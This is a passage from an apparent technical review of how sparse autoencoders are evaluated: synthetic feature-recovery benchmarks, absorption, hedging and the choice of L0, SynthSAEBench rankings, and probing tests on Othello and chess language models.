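An obvious comparison is the score of an autoencoder that already has the true dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues did not report this score, but it can be estimated roughly for the data with equal frequencies. For simplicity, suppose that exactly 20 features are active, each with a strength of 1, and that the encoder also uses the true directions.

For an active feature, the encoder computes 1 plus interference from the other 19 active features. For an inactive feature, it computes only interference, which is the sum of 20 random cosines. Each cosine has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sum has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45. With 3,180 inactive features, about 40 will exceed 1 by chance, which is twice the number of active features. If the activation rule keeps the 20 largest values, only about 7 will belong to active features.

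Training could adjust the encoder, but other linear encoders should not do much better, because the 3,200 directions are spread almost evenly through the space. An autoencoder can therefore have an almost perfect dictionary and still activate mostly the wrong latents. TopK's 99.9% measures its decoder directions, not whether the latents fired on the right inputs. By the same calculation, the problem would be milder at the size of Gemma-2-2B. With 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, about 115 of the 160 largest values would be correct.

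These mistakes also limit explained variance. Take first a dictionary of 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the data. For any input x, the 20 closest directions have cosines with x of roughly 0.25 to 0.35, and their squared cosines average about q = 0.08. When an autoencoder adds up k such directions, their components along x reinforce one another while the rest partly cancel. With the best overall scaling, the explained share of the variance is about

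kq / (kq + 1 − q)

For k = 20, this is 1.6 / 2.52, or about 0.63. A similar estimate for the true dictionary, with 7 correct latents and 13 wrong ones, gives about 0.7. The measured value, 0.67, is between the two.

These estimates are approximate, and training can improve on a random dictionary without finding any features. But they suggest that explained variance could hardly distinguish success from failure in this experiment. An autoencoder could reach most of the 0.67 without learning any of the features, and one with the exact dictionary would barely exceed it. The result is good evidence that an explained variance near 0.7 does not imply recovery when the true features are this crowded. It is weaker evidence about cases where a correct dictionary would reconstruct the data almost perfectly and a random one would not.

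A better encoder might not solve the problem. Suppose it repeatedly picked the direction closest to what remained of x and subtracted that direction's contribution. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the first step would remove about 0.35², or 12%, of the squared length. If later steps did about as well, only 8% would be left after 20 steps, for an explained variance of around 0.9. An encoder that can choose 20 of these directions can therefore approximate almost any vector.

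### Why TopK succeeded

The encoder's limits apply to all four architectures, so they alone cannot explain why TopK found 99.9% of the features and BatchTopK found 0.1%. TopK's result shows that the data contained enough information to learn the dictionary and that a one-step encoder could learn it. The other architectures most likely failed because of how they were trained or how their activation rules affected training.

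Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler rule may be more stable on this data. TopK activates exactly 20 latents for every input. The other three autoencoders use a cut-off that applies across inputs (the Matryoshka autoencoder here was a variant of BatchTopK), so an input can have very few active latents or very many, particularly early in training. This difference might explain the pattern, but the experiment did not test it.

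Other training choices could affect recovery. The paper specifies the learning rate, batch size and amount of data for its language-model autoencoders but not for the synthetic ones. Varying these settings for BatchTopK would show whether they improve recovery. Another test would be to start BatchTopK from the dictionary that TopK learned. If it stayed there, the problem would be in reaching the right dictionary, but if it drifted away, that would mean its loss is lower for a wrong one.

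Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified data. They point out that on Gemma-2-2B, TopK autoencoders with parts fixed at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. This is a reason to distrust the scores, but because the scores do not measure recovery, it does not show whether TopK recovers features in a language model.

TopK is also sensitive to its settings. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested it on a trained toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, so between one and two were active on average, and the network represented 22 of the 32 well. The autoencoders had 128 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if the cosine with its best match was at least 0.9, ignoring the sign. The results are averages over three training runs:

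| k | Reconstruction loss | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder that recovered every feature had a reconstruction loss 34 times as high as the one that recovered the fewest. Ranking the four autoencoders by reconstruction alone would have exactly reversed their ranking by features recovered. An autoencoder with a penalty on the latents' values recovered 77% of the features, fewer than TopK at the same L0 of about 4.

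The chance level matters here because the space has only 8 dimensions. A random direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with a given feature, ignoring the sign, about once in 1,060 draws. A dictionary of 128 random directions would therefore recover about 11% of the features, the same share as the trained autoencoder with k = 13, which had the best reconstruction of the four.

This experiment and the one with 3,200 features both found good reconstruction alongside poor recovery, but for different reasons. In the toy network, the autoencoders had different values of k, and reconstruction is easier with more active latents. In the larger experiment, all four architectures had the same target L0, so the comparison was fair in terms of sparsity.

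At a fixed L0, reconstruction may still help identify the best of several autoencoders. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated their comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, explained variance and mean max cosine similarity ranked the four architectures in the same order at k = 20, with TopK first. An explained variance of 0.8 might therefore be of little use by itself, but more informative when compared with another autoencoder's 0.9 on the same data.

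### When the true dictionary is unique

Several dictionaries may also fit the data equally well, in which case no training method could reliably find the true one. Korznikov and colleagues mention this as a reason to expect an autoencoder to reconstruct the data well without recovering the true features. In dictionary learning, the true dictionary is called identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data, apart from changes to the order and length of its directions.

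With a known dictionary of random directions in 100 dimensions, an activation vector made from 20 features has only one description that uses 20 features. If two such descriptions gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 40 directions that adds up to zero. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so every weight in that combination must be zero and the two descriptions must be identical. The same argument works for up to 50 active features, but it does not guarantee that an encoder can find the description.

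The vectors can also determine the dictionary, as a small example shows. Suppose there are three features in three dimensions, pointing along the three axes, and two are active at a time. Every vector then lies in one of three planes, each spanned by a pair of axes. A dictionary of three directions that describes every vector with two of them must have a pair of directions in each plane. Three directions form only three pairs, so each direction must lie in two of the planes. Any two of the planes meet in a single line, which is one of the original axes, so no other dictionary works.

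The argument extends to more features and dimensions, but it requires exactly sparse, noise-free vectors and a sample that covers enough different combinations of features. The synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues meet the first two conditions, and TopK's near-complete recovery indicates that the sample was large enough when the frequencies were equal. BatchTopK and JumpReLU therefore probably found the kind of approximate solution that is easy to find when directions are crowded, rather than a different dictionary that fits the data exactly. Their explained variance of 0.67 cannot confirm this, since even the true dictionary would score only about 0.7 with a one-step encoder.

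Even a unique dictionary can be hard to learn. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, though, and training can succeed on random directions, as the Conjecture experiment and TopK's result both show. The Conjecture team also cited theoretical work in which autoencoders recover the true features under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative values.

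These assumptions may not hold for a language model. Its activations may not be exact sparse sums, and its features may not occur in enough different combinations. If two features were always active together, we could find the plane containing their directions from the activation vectors, but perhaps not the directions themselves. It can help if feature values are never negative, because the vectors then fill only the wedge whose edges are the two directions. But if the two features always had the same relative strength, their combined contributions would lie along one line, and no method could separate them from the activations alone.

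## Synthetic data with correlated and nested features

In the test with 3,200 features, each feature was active independently of the others. Concepts in text are rarely like this. A passage about snakes is more likely than most to mention venom, and some concepts imply others, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". When features are related in these ways, a dictionary that mixes them can have a lower loss than the true one, and in that case better training would not recover the true features.

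### Absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction f₁ and "snake" as an orthogonal direction f₂, each with strength 1 when active. If we ignore all other features, most words that start with S have the activation vector f₁, and the token "snake" has f₁ + f₂. An autoencoder with the true dictionary needs two active latents for "snake". If the second latent instead had the decoder direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2, it could reproduce "snake" by itself with a value of √2, and the "starts with S" latent could stay at zero.

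For a text of 1,000 tokens in which 50 start with S and five of those are "snake", the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | True dictionary | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on the 45 other S-words | 45 | 45 |
| Active latents on the 5 "snake" tokens | 10 | 5 |
| Total active latents | 55 | 50 |
| Sum of the latents' values | 55 | 52.1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the text perfectly, but the second activates fewer latents and has a smaller penalty. An ordinary encoder can implement the second dictionary. With encoder weights f₁ − f₂, its first latent has a value of 1 on other S-words and 0 on "snake". With weights √2 × f₂, its second latent fires only on "snake". If the autoencoder has a fixed number of active latents, it can use the freed latent to represent something else, which may also improve reconstruction.

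Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this error absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2025) because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. Someone who read the first latent as "starts with S" would be right about 45 of the 50 words but could not predict the exceptions. Absorption does not worsen the reconstruction here because "snake" always starts with S. If f₂ sometimes occurred without f₁, the combined latent would wrongly add f₁ in those cases.

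The example also shows why a comparison with the true features needs more than one score. The "starts with S" latent has exactly the right decoder direction but fires on only 90% of the words it should, an error that a score based on decoder directions would miss. The "snake" latent fires on exactly the right tokens, but its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with "snake", which a score based on firing would miss.

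### Hedging

Absorption can occur when the autoencoder has a latent for every feature. Hedging occurs when it has too few. In the simplest case there are two perpendicular features and a single latent, which has a value of 1 whenever f₁ is active and 0 otherwise. To minimize the squared error, the decoder's bias should equal the average activation vector on inputs without f₁. The decoder direction should equal the difference between the average with f₁ and the average without it, which is

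f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | no f₁)] × f₂

If a latent's encoder responds only to f₁, and f₁ and f₂ are independent, the latent learns the correct direction, f₁. If f₂ is instead active on a third of the inputs with f₁ and on no others, the best direction is f₁ + f₂/3, which has a cosine of 0.95 with f₁. Using this direction instead of f₁ reduces the average squared error on inputs with f₁ from 1/3 to 2/9. If the two features occur together less often than they would by chance, the latent subtracts some of f₂. An encoder that also responded to f₂ could reduce the error further.

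Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described the problem in *Feature Hedging* (2025). Unlike absorption, it does not depend on a reward for sparsity, since the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not its direction is correct. It occurs because the incorrect direction gives a better reconstruction. A second latent for f₂ would remove that advantage, but a wider dictionary also has room for more specific latents like "snake", which can absorb general features, so adding latents may replace hedging with absorption.

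### The wrong L0

An autoencoder can also learn wrong directions when it has enough latents but uses too few at a time. Suppose that of 1,000 inputs, 40 contain only f₁, 40 contain only f₂ and 20 contain both. If the features were independent and equally frequent, they would occur together in only about four inputs. A TopK autoencoder has two latents but k = 1. If its latents match the true directions, it reconstructs the 80 single-feature inputs exactly and loses one feature on each of the other 20, so the total squared error is 20.

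If each decoder direction turns towards the other by an angle θ, and the encoder uses the same directions, the total error becomes

80 sin²θ + 20 (1 − sin 2θ)

The total is smallest at about 13 degrees, where it is 15.3. Making both directions wrong reduces the autoencoder's error by almost a quarter. It would therefore score better on reconstruction than an autoencoder with the true dictionary at the same L0.

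When L0 is too high, many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct the inputs as well as the true one. With k = 2, for example, the directions could turn away from each other to d₁ = (0.96, −0.28) and d₂ = (−0.28, 0.96) and still reconstruct every input exactly. Then f₁ is 1.14d₁ + 0.33d₂, f₂ is 0.33d₁ + 1.14d₂, and a linear encoder can compute these coefficients. Both latents fire on every input that contains either feature, and the reconstruction loss does not favor the true directions. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that L0 has a correct value, and that autoencoders learn mixed features when it is set too low or too high.

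### A larger benchmark

Researchers studied all three errors in small synthetic datasets, each designed for one problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* to combine the problems at a larger scale and give everyone the same data. The generator produces an activation vector in four steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature from a correlated normal distribution, and activates the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. Each feature has its own threshold, which determines how frequent it is.
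2. It arranges some features in trees and deactivates any feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are active, it keeps one at random, much as a single animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
3. It draws a strength for each active feature, and makes a child stronger when its parent is strong.
4. It adds up the feature directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant vector.

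The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. There are 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. The trees contain 10,880 of the features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. The correlations in the first step are weak, with a standard deviation across pairs of features of only about 0.05 (calculated from the published settings), so most of the dependence comes from the trees.

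The feature directions start out random, and a short adjustment then pushes them apart. The average feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be similarly crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The normal approximation for random directions gives about 0.13 there, so their estimate is reasonable.

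Features are much easier to recover in this benchmark than in the earlier test, which had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. By the compressed sensing rule of thumb, recovery needs about 34 × ln(16,384/34), or 210 dimensions, and the benchmark has 768. Interference is also weaker, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 times a typical feature's strength, compared with 0.45 in the earlier test. A linear classifier should therefore detect most features. As expected, the supervised probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974.

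F1 combines two error rates. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its feature is really present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For autoencoders, the benchmark matches each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction and computes F1 for the pair. It also reports the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends only on the decoder. To compute it, the benchmark pairs latents with features one to one to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity, then averages that similarity over the pairs. Unrelated random directions would get an MCC of about 0.15.

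### How the architectures rank

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because language models probably also have more features than their autoencoders have latents. The 4,096 most frequent features account for about 25 of the 34 active at a time. At an L0 of 25, *SynthSAEBench* has these results, averaged over repeated training runs:

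| Architecture | Explained variance | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.693 | 0.446 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.879 |
| ReLU with a penalty | 0.765 | 0.604 | 0.556 |

The Matryoshka autoencoder recovers features best but is second from last on reconstruction. Across the five architectures, the rank correlation between explained variance and MCC is exactly zero. This table is evidence against relying on reconstruction to choose the best of several autoencoders, although it had seemed useful for that in the earlier results with a fixed L0.

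The clearest case is Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, like the step-by-step encoder in the previous section. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the space more crowded by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As they did, the other architectures reconstructed the vectors less well, but Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. This fits the earlier estimate that such an encoder can approximate almost any vector in a crowded space.

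By a rough calculation, an autoencoder that perfectly represented only the 4,096 most frequent features would explain about 75–80% of the variance, because the rarer features account for the rest. Matching Pursuit explains 83.5%. On this benchmark, an unusually good reconstruction may therefore be a sign that an autoencoder has learned the wrong features.

### Behaviours also seen in language models

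In support of the benchmark's realism, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings from language models that it reproduces:

- Matryoshka autoencoders do well on downstream tests despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit has the opposite pattern.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well.
- Autoencoder latents detect features less well than supervised probes, with a best F1 of about 0.88 compared with 0.974.
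- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.

The last two results are weak evidence. A probe trained on labels for a known linear feature has an advantage over an autoencoder that never sees the labels, and a detector that fires more often usually both catches more true cases and makes more false alarms. The rankings of architectures are better evidence, because the synthetic data could have produced a different order.

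However, the benchmark may favour the Matryoshka design, because two-thirds of the benchmark's features belong to trees and Matryoshka autoencoders draw broad features into their first latents. On the independent features of Korznikov and colleagues, they did no better than BatchTopK. In other versions of the benchmark, with stronger correlations, different feature frequencies and strengths, or deeper trees, Matryoshka generally kept its lead in F1 and MCC. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, the ReLU autoencoder had the best MCC.

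### A second set of results

Korznikov and colleagues tested four architectures on the same data. They measured recovery with the mean max cosine similarity:

| Architecture | Explained variance, k = 20 | Similarity, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Similarity, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
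| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the benchmark confirms their earlier finding, since TopK recovers features best and the other architectures combine high explained variance with low similarity. But their results seem to contradict those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who report an MCC of 0.753 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 20. Korznikov and colleagues report 0.322, and they rank Matryoshka last instead of first.

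Part of the gap arises because the two scores average over different sets of features. With 4,096 latents, MCC averages over 4,096 pairs and leaves out the 12,288 features without a partner, while mean max cosine similarity includes every feature. If a quarter of the features had a cosine of 0.75 with their closest latent and the rest had only the chance level of about 0.13, MCC could be 0.75 while mean max cosine similarity would be about 0.29.

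The averaging cannot explain TopK's results, though. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, each latent would have to be the closest match for four features on average. The squared cosines of one direction with four perpendicular features add up to at most 1, so the average cosine is at most 0.5. Some features overlap slightly, which would raise the limit a little, but hardly to 0.825. Korznikov and colleagues must have used a larger dictionary or averaged over only some of the features. They do not state the dictionary's width for this experiment, but in their own synthetic test it equalled the number of true features.

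If it did so here too, the autoencoders had to find rare features that the recommended setup leaves out, and the low scores may mean that they really failed to find them. This would match their earlier experiment, in which almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The two sets of results would then be compatible, because an autoencoder with 4,096 latents can learn the common features fairly well while a wider one still misses most of the rare ones.

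Differences in training may explain why Matryoshka's ranking changed. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own synthetic experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many Matryoshka latents almost never fired when L0 was low, and added a loss term for each group of latents to reduce this. Even so, their Matryoshka autoencoder scored slightly below BatchTopK on MCC at an L0 of 20. They did not list results for TopK, so their table has no result to compare with TopK's lead. Training all the architectures at both widths, with the same settings and both scores, would settle most of the disagreement.

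All four architectures also had a higher similarity at k = 100 than at k = 20, even though only about 34 features are active at a time. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that too high an L0 produces wrong features, because the similarity depends only on decoder directions and the damage can appear in the encoder. In *SynthSAEBench*, BatchTopK has almost the same MCC at L0 values of 20 and 25, but its F1 drops from 0.818 at 20 to 0.732 at 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the better F1 at 20 to absorption, which reduces the number of latents an autoencoder needs. The best L0 therefore depends on whether a researcher cares more about the directions or about when the latents fire.

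### Testing standard scores against the true features

Because the benchmark's true features are known, it can also test the scores that researchers use on language models. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on it, using five architectures at seven L0 values each, and compared their scores on synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests with their MCC and F1. He also included damaged autoencoders and an oracle, an artificial autoencoder that returns the exact values and directions of the 4,096 most frequent features.

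For sparse probing, he replaced human labels with questions such as whether a particular feature was active, or whether one of two features was. On single features that the autoencoders had room to represent, probing accuracy with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC. On rarer features, which served as a control, the correlation was close to zero. So sparse probing tracked dictionary quality, even though it uses only the encoder. Because each probe has its own threshold, a latent that fires too often can still do well.

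The score distinguished poorly among the better autoencoders. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder exceeded 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The synthetic test is also more favourable than the real one, because its labels come from true features or combinations of them rather than from categories people chose.

The other two are SAEBench tests that delete latents. In spurious correlation removal, the deletions are meant to remove a classifier's bias. At the usual setting of ten deleted latents, its scores had a correlation of 0.65 with MCC, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 deleted latents, the correlation was −0.64, so autoencoders with better dictionaries tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation, where the deletions are meant to disrupt only one category, had a correlation of −0.03 with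 MCC at the usual setting.

The synthetic vectors come with no text or language model, so this comparison leaves out auto-interpretability, which needs text that a judge can read, and RAVEL, which needs a language model whose output can change.

### How realistic the data need to be

The main assumption in this synthetic benchmark is that each feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this may not hold for all concepts in a language model, since some may occupy curved surfaces, for example. The designers also had to choose how many features to include, how strongly they correlate and how deep their hierarchies are, because no one knows these values for a real model. These choices can affect the conclusions. When Chanin tried other plausible versions of the data, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

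Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that *SynthSAEBench* is a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume linear features, so if they fail on data built with linear features, they are unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues defend their use of independent features with a similar argument, and add that nobody knows how to include realistic correlations without making arbitrary choices.

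This reply works only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. The test with 3,200 features may not have met this condition, because its features were so crowded. The benchmark removes most of the crowding, which makes the argument more convincing. But its feature directions are still random, whereas a trained network might arrange related features so that they are easier to separate. Its trees are also stricter than many real hierarchies.

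When an autoencoder has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, hedging can make an imperfect dictionary the best solution to the training problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and regard it as the problem to solve, since autoencoders for language models are probably too narrow as well. Their results are good evidence that autoencoders can fail to recover features even when the features are linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training rather than the assumption that features are linear, but this does not follow for language models, where both could be at fault.

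The lower-bound argument also does not justify using the benchmark to choose an architecture. A design that does badly on easy data may be a poor choice for a language model, but the best design on synthetic data may not be the best on real activations. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit suggest that rankings on synthetic data sometimes carry over. A trained network with known variables would be a stronger test, because training, rather than a designer, determines how its features are arranged.

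## Chess and Othello models

Board games let researchers test sparse autoencoders on trained networks whose variables are partly known. A language model trained only on lists of moves develops its own internal representation, as a model of English would. But the moves determine the position exactly, so a short program can compute which piece is on each square, and researchers can compare an autoencoder's latents with the actual position. They still need separate evidence that the network represents the position.

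### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can change many squares, and a square can change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show the position.

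*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

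Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of a network with random weights. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than the 27–29% on the random network. The researchers concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form. If so, Othello-GPT would have been a poor test case for sparse autoencoders, which assume that features are directions.

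### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly on Othello-GPT because discs were labelled black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each. They therefore labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe trained with these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75% using black and white.

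The "mine/yours" and "black/white" labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. Suppose one direction in activation space has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another has +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when the product of the two values is +1. No weighted sum of the two values can reproduce this product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the activations contain the necessary information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported the same mine/yours encoding, with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last.

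Nanda and colleagues' random-weight control was only 34–37% accurate. This baseline seems too weak, since they got 61.8% without a network by always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on a random network were right on 71–73% of squares, which is probably a better estimate of what a random network preserves. Probes on the trained network are far more accurate than either control.

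To test whether the network uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations, for example to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The network therefore uses the board representation, at least in part, to choose its moves. From about the middle of the game, though, it often settled on the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that it may also use simpler methods when few squares are empty.

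### The chess model

Adam Karvonen, who later led the SAEBench project, extended this work to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Karvonen trained transformers on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models read each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict it one character at a time. The eight-layer model makes legal moves 99.6% of the time.

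Linear probes on the trained network classified each square as empty or as one of twelve kinds of piece, with 99.1% accuracy. Probes on the same architecture with random weights reached 75.0%, because most squares are empty and therefore easy to guess. When Karvonen calculated F1 for each kind of piece instead, the probes scored at least 0.97 for every kind on the trained network and between 0.48 and 0.68 on the random one.

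Karvonen also tested whether the model uses the position. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the model then treats the piece as absent, its moves should be legal on a board without it. The share of such moves rose from 41.0% to 90.4%. But deleting a pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probes' output.

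### Board state properties and coverage

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used both networks to test autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They also wrote programs to compute roughly a thousand board state properties, which are yes-or-no facts such as "a white knight stands on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 of these properties for chess, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. They added strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing its king to capture).

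They took activations only at the token just before White's move. At that point, "mine" always means White, so they did not need separate labels for each player's turn.

Their first score, coverage, measures whether single latents match single properties. A latent counts as "on" if its value is greater than a fraction t of the highest value it ever reaches:

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if zᵢ(x) > t × max zᵢ, and 0 otherwise

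For each property g, the experimenter finds the latent i and threshold t that detect it with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores over the set of properties G:

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ_g maxᵢ,ₜ F1(φᵢ,ₜ, g)

The thresholds run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 300 of 1,000 positions. Latent A fires in 60 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 59 of them. Those 59 are only a fifth of the positions with the knight on f3, so latent A's F1 is 0.33. Latent B fires in 280 positions, and the knight is on f3 in 210 of them, for an F1 of 0.72. When the threshold is raised to t = 0.2, latent B is on in 230 positions, 205 of them with the knight on f3, and its F1 rises to 0.77. If no other latent scores higher, the knight on f3 adds 0.77 to the sum. In the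 slides that accompany the paper, Karvonen and colleagues list best scores from 0.99 for a white pawn on b6 to 0.23 for a black queen on h7.

### What an uninformative latent scores

Coverage does not start at zero. A latent that always fires finds every true case of a property, so its recall is 1. If the property holds in a share p of positions, its precision is p, and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A latent that always fires scores 2p / (1 + p) on a property that holds in a share p of positions. This is 0.02 for a property that holds in 1% of positions, 0.18 for 10% and 0.67 for 50%. A latent that fires at random in a share q of positions scores 2pq / (p + q), which is lower but still well above zero when p and q are large. Coverage uses the best latent for each property, so with one latent that always fires, coverage is at least the average of 2p / (1 + p) over all the properties.

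This floor is much lower in chess than in Othello. A chess position has at most 32 pieces and there are 768 piece properties, so the average property holds in at most about 4% of positions. The floor is therefore at most 0.08, and lower in practice because players capture pieces. In Othello, discs cover about half the board on average over a game, so each colour occupies a typical square about a quarter of the time. An always-active latent would then score roughly 0.4.

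### Board reconstruction

The second score measures how much of the position the latents reveal together. Using 1,000 games, the experimenter looks for latents that detect a property with a precision of at least 0.95, however rarely they fire. On 1,000 new games, the prediction for each property is "yes" if any of its high-precision latents is on, and "no" otherwise. This gives a predicted board for every position, and the score is

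board reconstruction = average over positions of max_t F1(predicted board, true board)

Empty squares don't count, so an autoencoder without any high-precision latents would score 0.

In the earlier example, latent B contributes nothing at t = 0.2, because its precision is only 205/230, or 0.89. Latent A is right 98% of the time, so whenever it fires in a new game, the method predicts a white knight on f3. If the knight is there but A does not fire, the method misses the knight unless another high-precision latent fires. Suppose a position has 12 pieces and the active latents predict 11, of which 10 are right. Precision is then 10/11 and recall is 10/12, so the F1 for that board is 0.87.

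Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes a real latent of this kind. When it fired at all, a white knight was on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop was on g4 79% of the time. When its activation exceeded half its maximum, the bishop was there 98% of the time, so the latent predicts both pieces at that threshold.

Like sparse probing, both scores use only the encoder, so they can't show whether the autoencoder has found the directions that the network uses.

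### Results for trained and random networks

For piece positions, Karvonen and colleagues reported these best scores:

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

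In the same paper, a breakdown by property gives lower values for the chess autoencoders, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Both are still well above the random network's values.

Board reconstruction clearly passes the null-model test, since it almost vanishes when the network has learned nothing. The position depends on the whole sequence of moves and on the rules, and a random network does not compute it. (Much of what latents respond to in ordinary text can be read from single tokens, which is one reason why random weights give a different result for language.)

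The coverage results are harder to interpret. In Othello, a latent that fired in a random 30% of positions would score about 0.27 on a property that holds a quarter of the time, so the random network's coverage need not reflect any information about the board. The trained network's 0.52 is also less impressive given a floor of roughly 0.4. In chess, the trained network's 0.48 is far above the floor. The random network's 0.11 is slightly above it, perhaps because some piece positions are more common at certain stages of the game.

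Coverage can be close to half while reconstruction is high because many latents detect combinations of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. It is precise about both pieces but misses every position that has only one of them. A latent that is always right but finds only a share r of the true cases has an F1 of 2r / (1 + r). If three such latents each find a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, each has an F1 of 0.5, so coverage for that property is 0.5 even though the three together predict the knight perfectly. We would therefore expect a coverage of about 0.5 if the typical property were divided among a few precise latents.

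The strategic properties in chess show where a random network can also do well:

| Property | Reconstruction, trained | Reconstruction, random | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player may still castle | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
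| Player can give check | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

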